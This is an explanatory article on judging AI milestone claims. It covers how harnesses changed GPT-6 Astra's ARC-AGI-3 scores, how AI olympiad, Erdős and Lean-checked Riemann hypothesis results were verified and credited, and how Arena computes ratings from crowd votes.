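On the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize published both headline scores on 3 September 2026.

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, the model keeps its own notes from one move to the next but loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning. When the record grows too long, the adapter replaces it with a shorter version that keeps what the model needs, a process called compaction.

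ARC Prize also gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $100) | Adapter cost (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
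| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline figures come from different reasoning-effort settings. Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raised Astra's score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent at maximum effort, and from 54.8 to 99.9 per cent at high effort. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

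Astra's Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because, without hidden reasoning, it put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps. But ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the gap could partly be luck.

### Who may use the Provider Adapter

ARC Prize's testing policy lists the Provider Adapter as one of two official conditions and describes it generally, as a harness that uses context-management features designed by a model's provider. Nothing in the policy limits the adapter to OpenAI, and ARC Prize plans to report both conditions on its leaderboard. Press accounts, however, gave the impression that the adapter belonged to OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison called it OpenAI's custom harness (Willison), and Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with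 custom adapter*, described it as specific to OpenAI.

Astra used OpenAI's features, whereas another company's model would use that company's features. Comparing their adapter scores therefore means comparing two combinations of model and memory software, even though the harness has the same name.

The technology site Noqta reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, would forbid developers from using harnesses built to solve the benchmark but let them use general settings available to every customer. It also reports that a harness tailored to particular public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at zero on another. A general memory setting gives the model no information about any game, so a high score with that setting is better evidence that the model can learn.

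### The case for each score

The argument for using the 62.7 per cent figure is that every model uses the same minimal interface, so a difference between two models' scores is less likely to come from the software around them. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

OpenAI had argued for the other kind of harness in July, before Astra's release. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose to 38.3 per cent and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings and uses the same settings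 in its products, so it argued that a test without them measures something customers never encounter.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it ran that comparison itself on public games. But ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the main point. A neutral interface is also less fair to models that learned to rely on memory it takes away. The people in the human baseline kept their memories throughout, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions they played under.

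The Standard score is better for ranking models against one another. The adapter score is more relevant to a milestone such as "an AI system can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people", because the milestone concerns what a complete system can do and the adapter does not supply answers.

Mixing the two conditions gives a misleading picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol, still an enormous gain in a short time, but the published comparison made it look like thirteen times. TNW admits making this mistake in its own launch coverage.

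The comparison with people also depends on the harness. In OpenAI's launch announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, says that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 per cent of levels, "effectively reaching human parity". According to ARC Prize's fuller account, this figure comes from the adapter runs at maximum effort, in which Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run its own programs. For a maze game, for example, Astra built route-finding software. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

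### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

Before Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation had defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching or exceeding human efficiency on new games, averaged across all the private ones. Astra has done this on the semi-private set with the adapter. The last part of the definition is arguably still untested, because ARC Prize keeps the fully private set for its competition to limit the risk of leaks. This is a fairly weak objection, given Astra's near-perfect score on 55 unpublished games.

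ARC Prize says that Astra "clears this bar" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Before this result, when it launched the games, it had already said that mastering them would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover a small part of that. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true of real-world work. A person can therefore accept the 99.9 per cent in full and still reject company executives' claims that AGI has arrived.

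### What a report of a pass should state

These cases suggest seven conditions that readers need before they can interpret a pass.

| Condition | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Length | The time, messages or actions allowed, and how many the system used |
| Judges | Who they were, how many took part, and what they knew about AI |
| Prompt | The full wording, and how many other prompts the testers tried first |
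| Harness | What the system could remember, which tools it had, and whether other developers can use the same setup |
| Attempts | Every run, model and setting, including those that failed |
| Cost | The total and the cost per task, at public prices |
| Human baseline | Who the people were, whether the figure includes those who gave up, and whether they worked under the same conditions |

Attempts are easy to undercount because some happen before the official test. Jones and Bergen tried five prompts with seven language models in an exploratory study and used the best combinations in the main one. This was legitimate, since they disclosed it and then collected new data, but GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is still the result of a search for a good prompt. ARC Prize published Astra's scores at six settings for each harness. Choosing the best setting makes little difference with the adapter, where scores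 range from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, but a large difference with the Standard harness, where they range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent.

ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all 12 of Astra's runs cost more, and ARC Prize has not said why it made an exception. The 99.9 per cent run cost an average of about $342 a game over 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses for finishing. Astra matched people's efficiency in actions but cost roughly 27 times as much per game.

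The claim that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test is much easier to judge when it includes the test conditions: "In 73 per cent of 254 five-minute games, judges who were students or paid online workers thought GPT-4.5, given a persona prompt, seemed more human than a real person."

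## Checking claims in mathematics

A correct proof stays correct no matter who reads it or what software produced it, whereas a Turing test result can depend on the judges and a game score on the harness. This gives mathematics a firmer standard of success than any other field with AI milestones. Mathematicians have still disputed several of the biggest claims of 2025 and 2026. They have argued about who graded the work, whether the result was new, whether it answered the original question, and how much of it should be credited to the AI, but rarely about the logic.

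### Who marked the olympiad papers

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems, each worth seven points, over two days. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its language models had solved five of that year's six problems, for 35 points out of 42.

Google DeepMind arranged for the olympiad's coordinators to mark its model's answers by the same rules they use for students' papers. OpenAI had three former olympiad medallists mark its model's answers and finalized each score once all three agreed. It also published the proofs, so anyone could look for mistakes.

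The choice of marker mattered because the threshold for a gold medal that year was 35, and losing one point would have turned either result into a silver. If a strict marker had an independent 5 per cent chance of taking a point off each of the five proofs, the system would miss gold 23 per cent of the time. OpenAI chose its own markers, though they may well have been as strict as the official ones.

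In their official marking, the olympiad's organisers could confirm only that the proofs were correct. They said they could not check how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped the models.

A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof had written its answers in Lean, so markers had much less to dispute. But people first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days on some of them. The 2025 models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. This was closer to what students do, but the verdict again depended on human markers.

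Epoch AI accepted the marks but argued that the result was little evidence of progress. It considered the five problems that the models solved fairly easy by olympiad standards, and the sixth far harder. A model that had just become able to solve the easier problems would therefore get the same score as one that could almost solve the hardest. Using the gold threshold makes the result a worse measure of progress, because the threshold depends on how that year's students did.

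Ajeya Cotra's scorecard reports that by August 2026 several AI systems had perfect scores on that year's olympiad. It is not clear whether the organisers confirmed the scores. This makes little difference to Cotra's milestone, which required only a correct proof of the hardest problem, because any good mathematician can check a published proof. Confirmation matters more for the claim that the scores were perfect, since a single deducted point would make it false. If the hardest problem of 2026 was about as hard as in most years, Epoch AI's objection to the 2025 result no longer applies.

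### Whether the Erdős solutions were new

Olympiad problems have known solutions, so nobody expects a contestant's proof to be a discovery, but a solution to a research problem can be one. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand research problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, objected that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed. Weil then deleted the post.

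The model's literature search was useful, since an old paper may solve a problem in passing, in another language or in different terms. But the claim was that the model had solved the problems, when it had found published solutions. Checking the proofs would not have exposed this mistake, because there was no reason to think the published proofs were wrong.

Formal verification does not show whether a result is new, either. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, records in a timeline of its work that a "vibe-coded" Lean proof resolved Erdős problem 707 that same month. Two mathematicians, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon, had found a counterexample to one of Erdős's conjectures and had a chatbot write the formal proof. The proof was correct, but they then discovered that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

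Nobody can prove that a problem has no earlier solution, so a checker can only search hard and say where they looked. The mathematician Terence Tao and others keep a public page on AI contributions to Erdős problems, which separates problems that an AI solved with no earlier solution known from those where one later turned up in the literature. Other categories cover joint work by people and AI, literature searches, and formalising existing proofs. An entry can move between categories when someone finds an old paper. The page includes a warning against using the number of entries as a score, because the problems vary enormously in difficulty and people seldom report failed attempts.

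The October episode is a poor guide to what AI can do now. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers observed that the model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, but thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

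### The claim about the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are known as the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

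Mistaken claims that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved are common. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won both of the highest awards in mathematics, presented five pages of what he said was a proof at a conference. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* quotes Daniel Litt, the mathematician who later bet on AI-written number theory papers, as calling it incorrect or "at best far from complete". In August 2026, Howlett had to explain in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis.

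On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had discovered a proof while working with Claude. The note sketches the idea and links to the proof, which consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. An expert told Quanta Magazine that the note read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

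Atiyah's proof failed, although he had a great reputation and his paper was short enough to read in minutes. Experts could make no sense of Alpöge's explanation, and without a proof assistant, mathematicians would probably have set his proof aside, but it has passed every check so far.

### What Lean checks

Lean works in two layers. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes the outer layer, the elaborator, as a large program that translates what a person or an AI writes, including shortcuts, into elementary logical steps. The inner layer, the kernel, is a small program that checks each step. A mistake in the elaborator should do no harm, because the kernel would reject the faulty steps.

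The kernel can establish that a statement follows from a few basic axioms, but not that the statement means what its title suggests. On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof described as checked in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the communities of developers and users of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, answers all four.

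| Question | How the communities answered it | What the check guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is Mathlib's existing definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted | A proof of an easier claim |
| Does the library compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported file | Broken or missing files |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate copy that relies only on Mathlib | A familiar name attached to an altered definition |
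| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof | A bug in Lean, or code that interferes with the checking |

The communities published the statement on 21 November, a day after the release, and said they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports the library, endorsed it.

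Refereeing a mathematical proof can take years. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, a panel of 12 referees spent four years on it and would only say that they were 99 per cent sure. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, and this took until 2014. Most of that time went into translating the proof into formal language. Alpöge and Claude had finished that step for their own result before anyone else saw it.

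### Whether the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis

The theorem statement is the only part that people have to check by reading, and it fits on a line or two. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that for every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, if s ≠ 1 and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Natural numbers in Lean start at zero, so the second condition excludes the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes s = 1.

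A small change could have made the theorem worthless. Suppose an author added the condition that the real part of s is greater than 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

Other people wrote the statement before Alpöge began his proof, so nobody can reasonably suspect him of adapting it to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding it to Mathlib, along with much of the theory of the zeta function, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The American Institute of Mathematics had also listed the hypothesis as an open problem in Lean, using Mathlib's definition and the word "sorry" to mark the missing proof. For an AI milestone, someone who will not be trying to prove the statement could likewise publish its exact form in advance.

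The library proves four more theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. News reports often call this the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians also use that name for claims about much wider classes of functions, which the proof does not cover. Sutherland (2026) specifies in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he means only Dirichlet L-functions.

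The same question was harder to settle in September, when OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports that the proof is logically flawless but that mathematicians disagree about whether it answers the original question. More checking in Lean could not resolve this, because they disagree about what the problem requires.

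### How much the proof checkers add

Lean has had bugs, so a proof could in principle pass by exploiting one. Members of the Lean community (2025) had discussed this in an online forum the previous December, and one of them distinguished tricks that exploit the software from theorems with the wrong statement. Comparing the statement protects against wrong statements. To protect against exploits, the checkers examined an exported copy of the proof, which contains no code that could run and tamper with them.

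Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks within hours of the announcement. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, so nobody had altered a definition. A separately written Rust checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three.

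Using several checkers makes an undetected bug much less likely. If a false proof had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past each of three checkers, and their faults were independent, its chance of getting past all three would be one in a billion. The faults are not fully independent, since all the checkers use the same logic, and a flaw in that logic could cause them all to accept a false proof. The developers of con-leche and a similar program, con-ron, dealt with this by formally proving that their checkers cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

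The certification came before every check had finished on every machine. At 22:05 UTC on 20 November, Sutherland was still running Lean's official kernel on the exported proof. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, described that run as unfinished on 22 November. The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the checkers that had examined the export, so presumably someone else's run had finished first. Sutherland's unfinished run mattered little because he had already checked every file separately with Lean's kernel.

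His log also records that older versions of con-leche and con-ron "declined" the proof, because they could not handle one type of definition in it. A summary with only passes and failures would have misreported these results.

Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo who checked the proof separately, both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent only operated the checkers, which are ordinary programs with no AI in them, so using it is less of a conflict of interest than it may appear. Both men published what others need to repeat the work, and anyone with about 50 GB of memory can run the fastest check in a few minutes.

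The strongest further evidence came on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) gives its length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. Six kernels accepted the compact edition the next day. The shorter proof is a rewrite of the first, not an independent discovery, but any bug that let the original pass would have had to remain after more than 99 per cent of the code was removed.

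The theorem is about as certain as anything in modern mathematics. According to Xataka, Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero".

### Lean claims that deserve more caution

Most people who say a proof is "checked in Lean" will not have dozens of volunteers testing the claim within a day. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for such people, warns that a block of Lean code is not enough. The code has to be in a proper repository that compiles, and the build has to include the file with the main theorem. If it doesn't, the project can compile without errors even though Lean never checked the proof.

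Axioms need the same attention. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to another family of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code compiled in an independent check but relies on three additional axioms, which Axiom Math had declared. Each is supposed to be a theorem from the published literature. Until someone checks that they match those theorems, Lean has only confirmed that the result follows if the three axioms are true. This is a respectable way to work, provided that headlines mention that condition.

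Some researchers already use verification to decide what to announce. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that in September Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on fluid equations, made three results public with Lean-verified proofs and held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

The time needed to formalise a proof is also falling fast. De Moura told Superinteressante that Buzzard had a five-year project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that in 2026 an AI did it in 11 days. If AI can do this for most published proofs, the mathematics task in the Marcus–Brundage bet may be achievable, and journals could ask for a formal proof of any result that an AI helped to find.

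### Who deserves the credit

The result of a Lean check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so readers have to rely mainly on what Alpöge says to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude.

Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the approach builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about simpler objects. Stepanov relied on a tool from calculus that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge instead used a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with suggesting how many to link together. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude supplied.

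The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes. Quanta Magazine observes that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Both judgements fit Alpöge's account, as does Gary Marcus's point about extensive human guidance. Marcus also says that the guidance took months, but Alpöge's timeline for the proof covers only about six weeks, from 6 October to the middle of November.

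But Alpöge works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that he made his announcement in the same week that Anthropic floated on the stock market. He called the timing horrible and denied it was cynical. The timing is a reason to want better evidence of who did what, though it has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. The best evidence would be the full record of his exchanges with Claude, which would show which ideas came from whom, how many approaches failed, and how often he had to correct the model.

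Even with that record, people could disagree, because authorship combines several things. David Holmes, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI signed by thousands of mathematicians, listed some of them for Quanta Magazine: having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer questions about the work. Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. Only Alpöge can take responsibility, and he cannot yet answer every question about the proof. The declaration says that credit and responsibility should stay with people, which is easy to apply to responsibility but harder to apply to credit when no person had the idea.

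A byline is weak evidence of how much of the work an AI did, because companies credit authorship differently. OpenAI has signed its recent mathematical results with only the company's name, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. The new preprint server Hexagon requires more informative disclosures. A person must take responsibility for each paper and state how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of the paper they understand.

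A headline such as "AI proves Riemann hypothesis" credits the AI without describing how people contributed. An AI system helped to prove the hypothesis, but by Alpöge's own description it had human guidance.

### What the Clay Institute requires

According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prize only if a qualifying outlet publishes the solution, at least two years pass, and the mathematical community generally accepts it.

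A Lean archive on a personal website is unlikely to count as publication in a qualifying outlet. If a journal published a paper in January 2027, the Clay Mathematics Institute could consider a prize in January 2029 at the earliest. On 22 November, a day after the certification, the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one of "historic significance", and the listing did not mean that the institute doubted the proof.

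The two-year wait gives people time to find mistakes, and a formal proof makes it much less necessary. A formal proof does not as easily replace the requirement of general acceptance. Mathematicians usually accept a proof because experts have read it and can explain it to others, and nobody has fully read and explained this one. They could also accept it because it passed the checkers, but the rules do not specify which kind of acceptance counts.

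They also do not cover a solution that a machine partly found because, as Bridson told the BBC, they date from "a pre-AI era". The institute is still undecided. It could pay Alpöge as the only person involved, divide the money among him and those who make the proof intelligible, or decide that the prize was meant for human work. Any of these would be a decision about the purpose of the prize and would not affect whether the hypothesis is true.

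The institute has been flexible about publication before. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, posted his work online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians published detailed accounts of it, and in 2010 the institute offered him the prize, which he refused. If someone else published an account of Alpöge's proof, that might be enough too.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a draft of a second proof, about 900 pages long, also became public. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, and said it was not ready for submission. His doctoral supervisor, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps. Experts will probably need months to check it by reading, while checking Alpöge's much longer proof took a day. If both proofs are correct, Masullo's may be the first that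 a person fully understands, even though Alpöge's will have been confirmed first.

### A proof that people can understand

Conrad also said it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" about the solution but slightly unsatisfied that it came from an AI, according to International Business Times. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao as saying that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the solution.

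Mathematicians have good reason to be disappointed. Almost everyone in the field already believed the hypothesis, so the proof changed few minds. They had hoped that a proof would explain why the hypothesis is true and give them methods for other problems. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that people prize such problems because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He had always seen the proof partly as a proxy for those ideas.

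It is too early to say that the ideas are missing. Root.cz reports that Rubinstein has explained the central argument in 15 steps, which connect the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions in a surprising way. That sounds like the new connection Tao had in mind, though specialists have barely begun to assess it. An earlier case is encouraging because human experts were able, in October, to unpack an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about where the zeros can lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes one mathematician who called the implications "staggering".

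Alpöge's proof looked harder to understand than it was because of its size. He wrote that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure. On 23 November he admitted he had been joking. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge also said that most of it was probably unnecessary, and Sernau's version two days later proved him right. The length of a machine-written proof is therefore a poor measure of how hard the theorem is.

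People quickly wrote explanations, but none is yet a complete proof that experts have read and approved. Rubinstein's draft, which had grown to 265 pages by 22 November, reduces the hypothesis to 13 numbered claims in classical language but doesn't fully prove any of them. Two other accounts run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI wrote much of both, and no independent person had reviewed either in full by the end of November.

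On 2 December, Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted a six-page note called "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans". MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says the note draws on Sernau's shortened proof and Rubinstein's guide, and leaves out the computational detail to show how the argument works. A mathematician can read the note in an afternoon and decide whether the strategy makes sense, but confirming every step still requires running the Lean code.

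## Turning crowd votes into a ranking

Software can't settle which of two cover letters is better the way it can check a proof. For open-ended work like this, one of the most cited measures is a public vote. The website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, collects votes on pairs of answers and turns them into ratings such as 1,527. Unlike an exam mark, a rating means something only when compared with another model's. The difference between the two shows how often people prefer one model's answers to the other's.

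### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor types any question or request. Arena chooses two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting. There are four choices: prefer A, prefer B, call it a tie, or reject both answers as bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site then draws two new models for the next message.

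Visitors can also pick two named models and compare them, but Arena does not count those votes in its rankings. Developers can enter unreleased models under codenames. Only versions they later release get a public rating, so developers have a reason to test several and release the one voters like best.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. Of these, 35.8 per cent were for Model A and 36.7 per cent for Model B. The other 27.5 per cent were for a tie or "both are bad".

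Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that favours pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most, which are those with few votes so far or with close results. If one model already wins nine battles in ten against another, further votes on that pair add little information.

Arena excludes some votes from its rankings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in July 2025 a limit on repeated prompts filtered out about 10 per cent of votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity, which accounted for less than 4 per cent.

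Since May 2026 the rankings have also included votes from people who came to chat with a single model. In a tenth of these chats, Arena switches to two anonymous models and invites the user to vote. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, so including them changed the mix of prompts as well as the number of votes.

### The company and its leaderboards

Chatbot Arena opened on 24 April 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it belonged to LMSYS, a research group that began as a collaboration between five universities, including Berkeley and Stanford. The investor-research site Sacra reports that the project became a company in April 2025 and has raised $250 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led the first round.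 The company, Arena Intelligence, sells evaluations, so the developers it ranks can also be its customers.

By January 2024, visitors had cast about 240,000 votes. On 22 November 2026, the site's main leaderboard, Text Arena, had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026). By then the site also had many other leaderboards.

| Group | Leaderboards | Basis of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Text, Search, Vision, Document | Votes on written answers, some of which draw on web searches, images or uploaded files |
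| Code | WebDev, Image-to-WebDev | Votes on websites and apps that the models build |
| Image | Text-to-Image, Single Image Edit, Multi Image Edit | Votes on pictures |
| Video | Text-to-Video, Image-to-Video, Video Edit | Votes on clips, now only from the person who wrote the prompt |
| Agent | Overall, with separate rankings for work, coding, tool use, alignment and others | Mainly signs of success or failure during real tasks, such as retries and users' corrections |

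The Agent rankings are not simple crowd votes. Within two weeks in the autumn of 2026, Arena changed how it scores two of the signals behind them, partly because a model earned no credit for avoiding mistakes under the old scoring.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena computes its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one number and predicts the result of any pairing from the difference between two numbers. If the ratings of models A and B are R_A and R_B, the chance that A beats B is:

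1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a vote between them. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning, or about a 91 per cent chance. The 400-point scale is a convention from chess ratings.

Suppose A wins 550 of 1,000 decisive votes (those that pick a winner) against B. The odds in A's favour are 550 to 450, or about 1.222 to 1. Solving the formula for the gap gives 400 × log₁₀(1.222), or about 35 points.

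Another thousand visitors would give a slightly different result. The standard error of A's share is √(0.55 × 0.45/1,000), or 1.57 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 51.9 to 58.1 per cent. This corresponds to a rating gap of about 13 to 57 points. Voters very probably prefer A, but a thousand votes are too few to show whether the preference is slight or substantial. Halving the interval would take about 4,000 votes in total.

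With 427 models there are almost 91,000 possible pairs, and many will have been paired rarely or never. Arena therefore fits all the ratings together, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most likely. Arena can then compare two models that have never been paired through the opponents they share. If A is rated 100 points above B and B is rated 100 points above C, the ratings predict that A beats B 64 per cent of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 76 per cent of the time.

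This works well only if one number per model is enough. If voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each pair tended to meet on different topics, no set of ratings could reproduce the results. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is an assumption, and they calculate intervals with a method that allows for departures from it. Even with a valid interval, though, an average may not be relevant to every user. Jung and colleagues found that the order of the models changed with the topic. About 30 per cent of the prompts they studied concerned software, so someone who wants help with poetry is reading a ranking that programmers heavily influenced.

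Chatbot Arena originally used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and people still often call its scores Elo ratings. Elo adjusts both players' ratings after each game, so the order of the games affects the result. This makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline over time. The ability of a fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so it is better to use all its votes at once, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

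### Ties and neighbouring ranks

The example of 550 wins leaves out ties, which can be counted as half a win for each model. The site's early code, quoted by a user in the online discussion *Human level representation?*, did this for both ties and "both are bad" votes. If these two kinds of vote together made up 27.5 per cent of the total, as in Jung and colleagues' data, there would be about 379 of them alongside the 1,000 decisive votes. A's share would drop to 53.6 per cent, and its lead would shrink from 35 points to 25.

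A tie may not justify shrinking the lead. Two models of very different ability can both correctly name the capital of France, so a tie on that question is weak evidence that they are equally good. Jung and colleagues cite research suggesting that ties depend more on the question than on the models.

Small leads are also hard to confirm. The table shows how many decisive votes between two models are needed for the 95 per cent interval to exclude an even split, if the votes fall exactly as the ratings predict.

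| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | About 460,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | About 9,500 |
| 26 | 53.7% | About 680 |
| 35 | 55.0% | About 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | About 45 |

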